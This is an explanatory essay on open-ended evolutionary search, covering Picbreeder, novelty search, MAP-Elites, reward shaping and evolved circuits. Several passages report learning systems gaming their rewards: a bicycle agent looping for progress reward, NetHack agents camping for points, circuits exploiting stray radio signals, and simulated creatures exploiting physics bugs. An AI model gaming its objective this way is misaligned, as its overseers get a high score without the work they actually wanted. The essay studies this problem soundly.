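Picbreeder was a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned a shade for that point. A user picked one or more of the 15 pictures shown, and the NEAT algorithm mutated their networks to produce the next 15. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes how users could also share their images and continue evolving each other's. The site set no target, yet its users arrived at recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars.

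In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve six images that the system had already produced. They used the same algorithm and kind of network, but scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target image. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it, out of 20 | Average generations in those runs |
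|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Networks of this kind can draw the skull, because one of them had already drawn it. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the score. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, and the user who bred them kept them because they were appealing for their own sake. Selecting for resemblance to the Eye would discard those ancestors, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would discard them more reliably. Even the successful runs produced larger networks, and those that matched Simple had about 23 connections on average, compared with 5 in the original.

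The contrast between 74 generations and 30,000 is less impressive than it sounds. The Skull's 74 generations involved about 1,100 pictures, whereas each automated run tried 4.5 million. But the Skull was one success among thousands of published pictures, and nobody had chosen it as a target in advance. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published images and puts the average human session at slightly more than 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, users must have looked at roughly 3 million pictures to build that collection, which is close to the number tried in a single automated run.

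Woolley and Stanley also concede that it would be virtually impossible for a person to breed the Skull again from scratch. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that a search without a target can find many worthwhile things, but poor evidence that it will find a particular thing somebody wants. Woolley and Stanley accept this and argue that a better test of an algorithm is whether it can keep producing interesting results. That answer is reasonable for someone studying creativity but less help to an engineer who needs a specific circuit.

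Missing stepping stones don't explain all the failures. The image Simple came from the first generation, so it required no stepping stones, yet six runs failed to match it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for Simple and let evolution adjust only the connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Warp was harder to match than the Eye, although Warp originally took fewer generations to evolve and had a smaller network.

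Another search method, gradient descent, can find the Skull when the Skull is the target. It calculates how each weight in a network affects the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the evolved Skull network into regular layers, gave it new random weights and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly. Gradient descent failed on the original, irregular structure. So whether a target misleads the search also depends on the network and the search method.

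But the trained network is worse to build on. Changing a single weight in the evolved network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while a similar change in the trained network produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the searches proceeded, since the evolved network had kept regularities such as left-right symmetry from its ancestors.

Picbreeder had no overall target, but its users still rewarded whatever they found interesting. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and measured how widely each collection of images spread through a space where similar-looking images lie close together. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, gives a score of 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for one bred by random choices. A model with its default settings scored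 0.614, barely above chance. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but these collections also contained many noisy, nondescript textures. Removing the target therefore isn't enough, because the results still depend on who or what chooses which images to breed.

### Do ambitious targets hide their own stepping stones?

These experiments are the main support for Lehman and Stanley's thesis that a score becomes less helpful as its target becomes more ambitious. Woolley and Stanley see no reason to expect the candidates closest to a target to be the best starting points for reaching it. A distant target requires more stepping stones, and its designer knows fewer of them. Responding to failure by describing the target more exactly may only make the score more misleading.

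The maze and picture results are good evidence that a sensible-looking score can be useless or harmful. They are weaker evidence that the problem gets worse as targets become more ambitious, because nobody has an independent measure of how ambitious a target is. The Avida experiment also shows that evolution can reach a distant target if its designer can reward simpler abilities along the way, so the thesis applies best where nobody knows what those abilities are.

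### What counts as new

Novelty search has trouble when it is too easy to do something new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A robot outside the maze can be novel just by setting off in a slightly different direction, without getting any better at navigating the maze. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) describes the more general problem that, in a large space of behaviours, the search may spend most of its effort in regions that never lead anywhere useful.

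A long description of behaviour doesn't necessarily cause this. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last one, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. It also solved the maze when the description recorded only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in, though it then took about three times as many evaluations.

The information left out of the description matters more. Final position suits a maze because the target is a position. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues point out that if the description recorded only the direction a robot faces at the end, a robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots on opposite sides of the goal could count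 as identical. With this description, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

The description therefore still depends on the designer's knowledge, though less than intermediate rewards do, because the designer doesn't need to know the route through the maze. But the designer still has to decide which differences between candidates are worth exploring, and for many problems that is not obvious.

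One compromise is to reward both novelty and closeness to the target. Lehman and Stanley describe a later study of the same maze in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while adding a reward for closeness made the solutions more exact. That makes sense if novelty is better for finding a route and closeness is better for the final approach. However, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* warns that putting a deceptive score back into the search can also bring back the deception. In its approach, a person selects promising robots and can run short bursts of novelty search or optimisation. This was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone in the mazes, so human judgement supplied something that the novelty measure lacked.

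### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combine performance and variety without adding them into one score. Their algorithm is called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges makes a grid, and each cell keeps the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. The algorithm works as follows:

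1. Generate some random candidates and place each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Put it there if the cell is empty or the current occupant performs worse. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

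In the maze with the pocket, the cells could be squares of floor. The robot at (6, 2) would then keep its place despite scoring zero, because the robots in the pocket occupy other squares and cannot displace it. It would also be as likely as any of them to become a parent. Candidates still compete on performance, but only against similar candidates.

Methods like this, which look for many different candidates that are each good of their type, are called quality diversity algorithms. They have found surprising solutions, including a robot gait that the robot's designers had thought impossible. They also allow a lineage to change direction, since the offspring of a tall, heavy robot may be the best short, light one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for the cells than separate searches aimed at one cell each. This supports the case for richer environments,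 because rewards for filling other cells helped evolution fill a given cell.

The user still has to choose the features, and can choose only a few. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Mouret and Clune also described their experimental data as preliminary.

*Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* reports that quality diversity matches images from Picbreeder much better than a search that selects only for resemblance to the target. Evolution can therefore make progress towards a picture chosen in advance if it also keeps candidates that don't resemble that picture.

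Some searches that use language models also keep such archives. Earle and colleagues cite evolutionary and quality diversity systems in which these models choose parents, judge which results are meaningfully different, or mutate code. Measuring how much an archive contributes when a language model writes the candidates requires comparisons with independent sampling.

Keeping variety on purpose may not always be necessary. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, kept the objective but split it into as many as 64 parts. In a deceptive maze, for example, they divided the floor into regions and measured a robot's progress towards the goal in each one. They chose each parent by lexicase selection, which puts the partial scores in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the next, and so on until one is left. The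 order changes for every parent, so a robot that excels in one region can reproduce even if its total score is poor.

Over 10 runs of each method, this approach reached the goal faster than MAP-Elites, and runs that rewarded only the total score never reached it. Splitting the score by time instead of place worked about as well, so the designer did not need to know which regions mattered. With 16 or 64 parts, the approach also beat MAP-Elites at finding a knight's tour, a route that takes a knight to every square of a chessboard exactly once.

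Lehman and Stanley end their paper by advising that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". Boldi and colleagues suggest breaking the goals into parts instead. Their result comes from only two deceptive problems, but it seriously challenges the idea that pursuing the objective is itself at fault. In their maze, the partial scores contained enough information to guide the search, but adding them into a single number hid it. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) observes that few studies have compared quality diversity with searches that pursue several objectives. Most have compared it with single-objective search, which is easy to beat on deceptive problems.

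## Rewards for something other than the target

The partial scores in Boldi and colleagues' maze each measured part of one objective. An experimenter who can't divide the objective usefully can reward something else. The alternative rewards differ mainly in how much the experimenter must know in advance.

Rewarding components of the target requires the most knowledge. Lenski and colleagues could reward Avida's simpler logic functions because they knew how to build EQU from them. For many targets, anyone who knew the components would already be close to a solution.

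A proxy is a quantity that the designer can measure and expects to rise as candidates approach the target. Examples are a robot's closeness to its goal, and the amplitude of a circuit's output when the target is a steady oscillation. The designer doesn't need to know the intermediate steps, but the proxy must rise along some route that evolution can follow, and must not rise faster towards a dead end.

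A designer who adds rewards without planning how they relate to the target doesn't need a theory of which steps lead there, but also has no particular reason to expect the rewards to help. The case for richer environments relies on rewards like these.

### Adding a bonus without changing the goal

Proxies fail when candidates can score higher on them without getting closer to the target. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine learning systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

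Reinforcement learning has a mathematical guarantee against one version of this problem. If a designer adds bonus rewards of a certain form, then under standard conditions any policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best with the bonuses is also best without them. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this theorem in 1999, and Wiewiora (2003) states it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which usually reflects how promising the state looks. When the learner moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives a bonus of *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) on top of the ordinary reward. Here *γ* is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

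Suppose a learner can take a side exit worth 6, which ends the attempt, or walk through a middle room to a goal worth 10. Let *γ* be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 at the start, 9 in the middle room and 0 at both endings.

| Route | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, no bonus | 6 | none | 6 |
| Goal, no bonus | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Exit, with bonus | 6 + (0 − 2) = 4 | none | 4 |
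| Goal, with bonus | 0 + (8.1 − 2) = 6.1 | 10 + (0 − 9) = 1 | 7 |

The bonus lowers both totals by 2, the potential of the start, so the goal still earns 3 more than the exit. But the bonus changes when the reward arrives. Without it, the first step towards the goal, into the middle room, earns nothing and the exit earns 6. With it, that step earns 6.1 and the exit earns 4, so even a learner that has never seen the goal has a reason to head towards it.

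The totals shift equally because the potentials cancel. Entering a state adds its discounted potential to the total, and leaving a step later subtracts the same amount. A learner that walks into the middle room and back gains 6.1 and then loses 7.2, which is 6.48 after discounting, so it can't increase its total by going in circles.

A simpler bonus can reward circling more than reaching the goal. Suppose the designer gives a flat 3 for every step from the start into the middle room and no penalty for walking back. Going straight to the goal is then worth 3 + 9 = 12. Walking back and forth forever is worth 3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81<sup>2</sup> + …) = 3/0.19, or about 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With a flat bonus of 2, going straight to the goal would still be better, by 11 to 10.5. Researchers ran into this problem when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They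 rewarded progress towards a destination, and the program learned to ride in a loop.

The theorem establishes which policy is best, but a learner may take a long time to find it. If the middle room had a potential of −20, the first step towards the goal would earn −20 and the second would earn 30. The total is still 7, but a learner that explores little may never take the second step. Wiewiora proved that, for several common learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. When these initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

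Evolution gets less from the theorem than reinforcement learning does, because a fitness function usually scores a whole attempt. If all candidates start in the same place and the potential is zero at the end, the bonus changes every total by the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Counting the potential of the final state makes the bonus favor candidates that end at a higher potential, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. If the potential in the maze with the pocket is 10 minus the distance to the goal, and there is no discounting, a robot's total bonus is its potential where it stops minus its potential at the start. A robot that stops in the closed end of the pocket gets a bonus of 8, the same deceptive score as before.

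### Playing NetHack for points

NetHack is a computer game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from a dungeon of more than 50 levels, then get through five extremely hard final levels. Much of the dungeon changes with each game, so memorising a route is little help. Agents won too rarely to learn from winning, so researchers rewarded them with the in-game score, which rises as a player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper. Many of the agents stayed on the early levels.

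The score solved the problem of sparse reward, since agents could earn points from their first fights. But monsters keep appearing, so an agent can go on earning points near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. As with the flat bonus for entering the middle room, the agent keeps its points even if it makes no further progress.

Camping on the early levels can make sense even for a player who intends to win, because characters grow stronger by fighting and one that descends too early is likely to die. Such a player eventually moves on because winning requires the amulet. The game's score suits people who already want to win, but it is a poorer guide for an agent that has no other reason to go deeper.

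### Feathers, ear bones and hindsight

Natural evolution often puts old structures to new uses, even though no designer chooses a proxy. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named this exaptation in 1982. Feathers are the usual example. Before any animal flew with them, they may have kept dinosaurs warm and helped them attract mates.

Mammals have three small bones in the middle ear, the hammer, the anvil and the stirrup, which carry vibrations from the eardrum to the inner ear. The hammer and anvil evolved from bones that formed the hinge of the jaw in the distant ancestors of mammals. A second hinge later evolved between two other bones, and some fossil animals have both hinges side by side. Once the new hinge could take the strain of biting, the old bones could shrink and specialise in hearing.

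Both cases fit the argument for rich environments well. Selection favoured feathers and jaw bones for what they did at the time, and no early step had to bring an animal closer to flight or mammalian hearing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because biologists start from wings and ears and trace their history backwards. Selection can't reliably preserve a long series of useless parts, so the parts of almost any complex structure will have had some earlier use. This would be true even if rewarded structures rarely became stepping stones, so biologists can't tell from successful lineages alone how often they do. To estimate that, they would also have to count the rewarded structures that never became stepping stones, many of which have left no trace.

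Nobody chose flight as the target beforehand either, so flight, like Picbreeder's skull, is poor evidence that evolution will find a particular thing somebody wants.

The old jaw bones probably also carried some sound to the ear while they were still part of the jaw. If so, selection was already rewarding slightly better hearing, and this is partly an ordinary case of intermediate reward.

In digital evolution, researchers can count the failures. In Avida, 27 of the 50 populations that could earn rewards for all the simpler functions never evolved EQU, even though the experimenters had chosen those functions with EQU in mind. To test the argument from rich environments, experimenters would have to choose which functions to reward without regard to the target.

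### Scattering rewards through a maze

Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, came close to doing this with Sugar Search. They modelled their mazes on Lehman and Stanley's and scattered rewards, called "sugars", over them at random. An agent's fitness is the number of sugars it reaches before any other agent does. Neither getting closer to the goal nor reaching it adds to the score.

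An agent that follows the others down a corridor finds no sugars left to collect, while one that turns off somewhere new can take all the sugars there. Competition for the sugars therefore acts much like a reward for novelty, but without keeping an archive or calculating how much agents' behaviour differs.

The agents were small neural networks with sensors for walls and for the direction of the goal. In each generation, the best tenth of 250 agents survived unchanged and the rest received random changes to their connection weights. Herel and colleagues made 50 runs of each kind, each lasting up to 1,200 generations. The hardest maze combined features of the other two.

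| Maze | Reward | Runs that solved it, out of 50 | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Closeness to the goal | 50 | 17.6 |
| Medium | Novelty | 50 | 10.4 |
| Medium | Sugars | 50 | 11.7 |
| Hard | Closeness to the goal | 0 | none |
| Hard | Novelty | 23 | 237.7 |
| Hard | Sugars | 35 | 153.3 |
| Hardest | Closeness to the goal | 0 | none |
| Hardest | Novelty | 14 | 345.3 |
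| Hardest | Sugars | 24 | 280.4 |

Scattered rewards clearly worked in mazes where rewarding closeness to the goal failed completely, but their advantage over novelty search is less certain. In Lehman and Stanley's own experiment, novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, with a smaller limit on evaluations. Herel and colleagues used a fixed network structure instead of NEAT, so their version of novelty search may have been a weak baseline.

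They also varied the density of the sugars, though only in the medium maze. A sugar on every pixel gave the fastest solutions, and thinning them out generally slowed the search, although a small reduction made little difference. This seems to be limited support for richer environments, because the medium maze is the one that a reward for closeness solves every time, and a higher density adds more of the same reward without adding a new kind. With sugar on every pixel, an agent earns reward for covering ground that no other agent has covered.

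The sugars are somewhat related to the target. The experimenters ignored the goal's position when they placed them, but they knew that the goal was a place and that agents would have to explore to find it. A harder test would add rewards for things unrelated to exploring the maze and measure how many the search could tolerate.

Tests on simplified versions of seven Atari games suggest when scattered rewards become a distraction. In Freeway, Sugar Search scored 53 on average, compared with 16 for evolution that rewarded the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 41, compared with 0. But it scored only 10 in Space Invaders, compared with 43, and 5 in Breakout, compared with 13. Herel and colleagues observe that rewarding the game score works better in games without distinct local peaks. Scattered rewards are therefore most useful when the obvious reward is deceptive, and they can make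 results worse when it is not.

Mixing the two kinds of reward had a small and uneven effect in the hard maze. With equal weight on sugars and closeness, successful runs took 122 generations on average instead of 153, but the number of successful runs fell from 35 to 30, and to 26 when closeness had three quarters of the weight. These differences could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if closeness speeds up some runs and traps others.

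### Changing the goal

Sugar Search varies where agents can find reward, but an environment can also change what it rewards. In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon reported that populations could reach a goal faster if the goal kept changing. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results and offers an explanation.

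One of their examples evolves circuits made of NAND gates, with inputs *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*. The first goal is (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*), so the circuit should output 1 only when *x* differs from *y* and *w* differs from *z*. The second goal replaces AND with OR. The environment switches between the goals every 20 generations and never rewards XOR by itself.

When the first goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced a compact circuit with no separable parts, for example one with ten gates. When the goal kept switching, it produced modular circuits, for example one with 11 gates in three modules. Two of the modules computed XOR, and the third combined their outputs. Only the third had to change when the goal changed.

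The researchers measured speed as the median number of generations needed to get from random genomes to a perfect solution. Switching sped up evolution more when the goals were harder. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed with a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up from switching is therefore about five times as large, so with switching it takes only about twice as long as the easier goal. In a 2007 Scitizen interview, *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution*, Kashtan said that evolution was faster "in some cases" and that the gain was largest when each new goal shared subgoals with the previous one.

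A system with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, illustrates the explanation. Suppose the first goal requires *a* + *b* = 1 and the second requires *a* − *b* = 1. Each goal has a whole line of solutions, but the lines cross only at *a* = 1, *b* = 0. A population that starts at (0.6, −0.2) and takes the shortest path to the first line arrives at (0.9, 0.1). When the goal changes, the shortest path to the second line takes it to (1, 0), which satisfies both goals. Changes that make no difference under one goal can improve fitness under the other, so switching goals keeps the population moving.

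This model explains only part of the speed-up. With a fixed goal, the population also reaches a line of working solutions quickly. Its slow movement along that line, towards the solution that takes the fewest resources to maintain, accounts for most of the time that switching saves. Evolving circuits, however, can go a long time without finding any working solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks the many local peaks of the circuit simulations, and they expect such peaks to make fixed goals even harder to reach.

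Switching goals requires almost as much knowledge as rewarding components. The experimenters never rewarded XOR separately, but they needed to know that both goals contained it. A natural environment might supply related goals without anyone planning it, but the simulations can't show how often that happens.

When Kashtan and colleagues switched between randomly chosen goals, evolution rarely went faster and often ended up with a poor solution to both. In a system with many adjustable numbers, the solutions to two random goals are unlikely to coincide or even be close to each other. Switching also doesn't help if each goal lasts long enough for the population to settle completely, because evolution then behaves as though the goal were fixed. If the goals stop changing, the modules gradually disappear, because less modular solutions take fewer resources.

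Even closely related goals don't guarantee an improvement. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, point out that most earlier studies used only one pair of environments, so they tested 105 pairs. Each simulated organism was a row of cells whose genes regulated one another, producing a two-dimensional pattern as the organism developed. Fitness depended on how well that pattern matched a target. Both targets in a pair came from the same simple rule applied to different starting rows, so an organism that captured the rule could match both.

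Switching targets, rather than keeping one fixed, raised the best fitness for some pairs and lowered it for others, with no overall trend, but average fitness generally rose. Petak and colleagues suggest that changing targets keeps populations off narrow peaks and on broader ones, where mutations do less damage.

To test whether switching targets helps only by moving populations off local peaks, the researchers took 15 of the pairs and replaced each switch with a burst of random mutations. The mutations raised fitness in 13 of the 15 landscapes, a more consistent benefit than switching gave. But the landscapes that gained most from the mutations were not the ones that gained most from switching, so the second target also had some other effect.

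Rewarding the first target sometimes misled the population. Under one rule, organisms adapted to the first target were on a slope in the fitness landscape when the second arrived, and many mutations improved them. Under another, they were on a wide plateau where most mutations had no effect, which left them worse placed than a random starting population.

Petak and colleagues found that neither the difficulty of the targets nor their overlap predicted how switching between them affected the best fitness. The only useful predictor was how widely fitness varied among mutants of the best organism when scored against the next target. After the researchers excluded two outlying rules, this spread accounted for about half of the variation in how much switching helped. But an experimenter can measure it only after evolving a population on the first target, which is too late to help choose the pair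 of targets.

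## Circuits that used their physical surroundings

Nearly all the experiments so far took place inside computer programs, where a candidate can use only what the program contains. Some researchers have instead evolved circuits on real hardware. A computer still mutates and selects the candidates, but it builds each one from physical components and measures its behavior. These environments are rich in that they offer many physical interactions a circuit can use, including some the experimenter never thought about.

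*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator. Evolution failed when he rewarded only oscillation and succeeded when he also rewarded noise, but some of the resulting circuits turned out to be radio receivers.

### From noise to oscillation

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how quickly the charge drains. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches, and each genome determined which switches closed.

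In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (the size of the voltage swing) of oscillation. This failed because transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which a random network is extremely unlikely to meet. He then rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise. An oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back to its input, so a circuit that amplifies noise already has part of what it needs to oscillate.

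For circuits with a frequency above 60 Hz, his fitness function was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub>/*f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

and for all other circuits it was just *a*. Here *a* is the average amplitude and *f* the average frequency over 20 samples, taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest frequencies among those samples are *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>, so the ratio rewards steadiness. The target was 25 kHz. The constant *k* converts frequency into volts, and because the equipment represented 25 kHz as 3 volts, *k* is 0.12 volts per kHz. The 60 Hz limit prevents the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from counting as oscillation.

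The circuits in this table are made up, but their scores follow from the formula, with amplitude in volts:

| What the circuit does | *a* (volts) | *f* (kHz) | *f*<sub>min</sub>/*f*<sub>max</sub> | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | not used | 0 |
| Amplifies mains hum | 0.05 | 0.05 | not used | 0.05 |
| Amplifies irregular noise | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Oscillates steadily at the wrong frequency | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
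| Amplifies a fairly steady signal from outside | 0.05 | 24 | 0.95 | 2.79 |
| Oscillates steadily at the target frequency | 0.1 | 25 | 1 | 3.10 |

Even the first 0.05 volts mattered, because Layzell's algorithm chose parents by rank. A circuit that scored 0.05 when all the others scored zero had the full advantage of first place. The device that measured frequency also needed a signal of more than 10 millivolts, so a circuit had to amplify something before it could score on the rest of the formula.

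With this fitness function, 10 of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell don't say how many runs failed under the first reward, so the comparison is less exact than the one in Avida, but it supports the same conclusion. Because amplitude is only a proxy, Layzell needed to know less about the solution than Lenski and colleagues did. He still doesn't fully know how the oscillators work. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit failed to oscillate.

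### Radio waves, an oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. When Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, he saw signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The fitness test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

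To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of at least 100 million ohms. Layzell had supplied the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors, but the evolved circuits also used them as components. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when someone held a hand nearby, and fell if that person made contact with earth.

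The reward for amplitude made both results possible by leading some circuits towards oscillation and others towards amplifying whatever signals reached them. The radio waves were in the room by accident, so the radio is good evidence that a rich environment offers solutions nobody planned. It isn't evidence that such solutions act as stepping stones, because Bird and Layzell don't report that any radio circuit later became an oscillator, and a circuit that already scores 2.79 has little to gain by becoming one.

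In earlier experiments, some other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to zero volts. Layzell confirmed this explanation by simulating a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope and finding that it worked.

Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Unlike the oscilloscope, the iron was not a working part of these circuits, since a design that Layzell loaded onto the board again oscillated whether the iron was on or off. But the design failed if he didn't set the switches in their original order. The circuit probably depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one switching sequence produced, and a tiny disturbance in the power supply was enough to disrupt it.

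### A chip that told two tones apart

Layzell had reason to think that evolution could do without capacitors. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolved circuit that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any timing components. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change, and let evolution configure a corner of 100 cells. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

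Thompson also had to find a reward that worked. Evolution failed with an early score based only on whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 0 from a 1. He then rewarded the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so even a slight difference earned something. But this reward was deceptive, because circuits that passed the input straight through to the output also produced small differences, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson solved this by calibrating the score so that such circuits earned zero.

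He also let either tone produce the high output, reasoning that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve. Around generation 1,100, the best circuit gave a steady high output for the slow tone, but by generation 2,800 the best circuit gave a low output for that tone.

The population of 50 circuits reached apparently perfect behaviour after about 3,500 generations, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The final circuit needed only 32 cells, which Thompson identified by holding cells at constant values and checking whether performance suffered. A few of these cells had no connected path to the output. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. According to Bird and Layzell, the timing relied on some subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that changed the internal delays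 with the input's frequency.

Human designers avoid such effects because they make it impossible to predict a chip's behaviour from its logic alone. Thompson's fitness function measured only the output, so it did not penalise circuits that relied on these effects.

### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in this way, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped flowing. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it draws more current and changes where the next threads grow.

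Pask rewarded the system by increasing its supply of current, which allowed more growth but did not specify what should grow. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affected the threads. If responding to one of these influences brought the system more current, the structures that responded could last. In about half a day, Pask trained a system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew systems that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

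The ear's threads competed for current within a single dish, as behaviours compete for reward in a learner. The ear had no genome and no population of dishes, so it did not evolve by natural selection in the usual sense. But as with the radio, its builder rewarded an output and left open which physical effect would produce it.

### Can a simulation produce a new sensor?

Bird and Layzell use both devices to argue that evolving a truly new sensor in simulation is practically impossible:

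1. A sensor is new if it responds to something that the organism did not use before and that no experimenter selected for it.
2. To simulate a sensor, a programmer must specify how each stimulus changes its state.
3. The programmer must leave out whatever seems irrelevant, or the simulation would take too much computing.
4. The programmer has therefore settled every possible interaction between sensor and environment before the run begins, and evolution can only choose among them.

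They conclude that only an unconstrained physical system in a real environment can construct a new sensor as nature does. Its components must also have no fixed roles and be sensitive to many kinds of influence.

Taylor (2021) argues in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* that a physical object has mechanical, electrical and chemical properties all at once, and that any of them can make exaptation possible, as with the bones of the middle ear. Objects in a simulation usually obey only one kind of law, so a simulated copper track that only carries current will never become an aerial.

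The first premise is easier to dispute. A stimulus could be new to a simulated organism because its ancestors never used it. Bird and Layzell reply that choosing an unused item from a finite list differs from constructing a sensor, because the world does not come already divided into stimuli. But the laws of physics also determine in advance what a circuit can do. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor observes that the possibilities life discovers were always there in physics and chemistry, and that a surprising organism shows that our model of the system was incomplete. On this view, the radio was new relative to what Layzell expected of the board, and a simulation can also do things its programmer did not expect.

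Simulations have in fact done so. Lehman and colleagues collected cases of simulated creatures that exploited errors programmers had unknowingly written into the physics code. These bugs refute the strongest form of the argument, because programmers can specify a simulation's rules without choosing, or even knowing, everything the rules allow. They do not refute the weaker claim that a simulation without radio waves cannot evolve a radio.

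The circuit that used the oscilloscope shows both the strength and the limit of the argument. A simulation reproduced its behaviour, but only after Layzell knew to include the oscilloscope. Someone who began by simulating the circuit alone would have had no reason to add a resistor to represent a measuring instrument.

The computation required limits how many such effects a programmer can include. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, warn that an adequate simulation may take as long as testing the real thing, and that simulating semiconductor physics in detail may not be feasible. A real chip doesn't need its physics simulated, so Thompson could test a circuit in five seconds without knowing how its cells affected one another.

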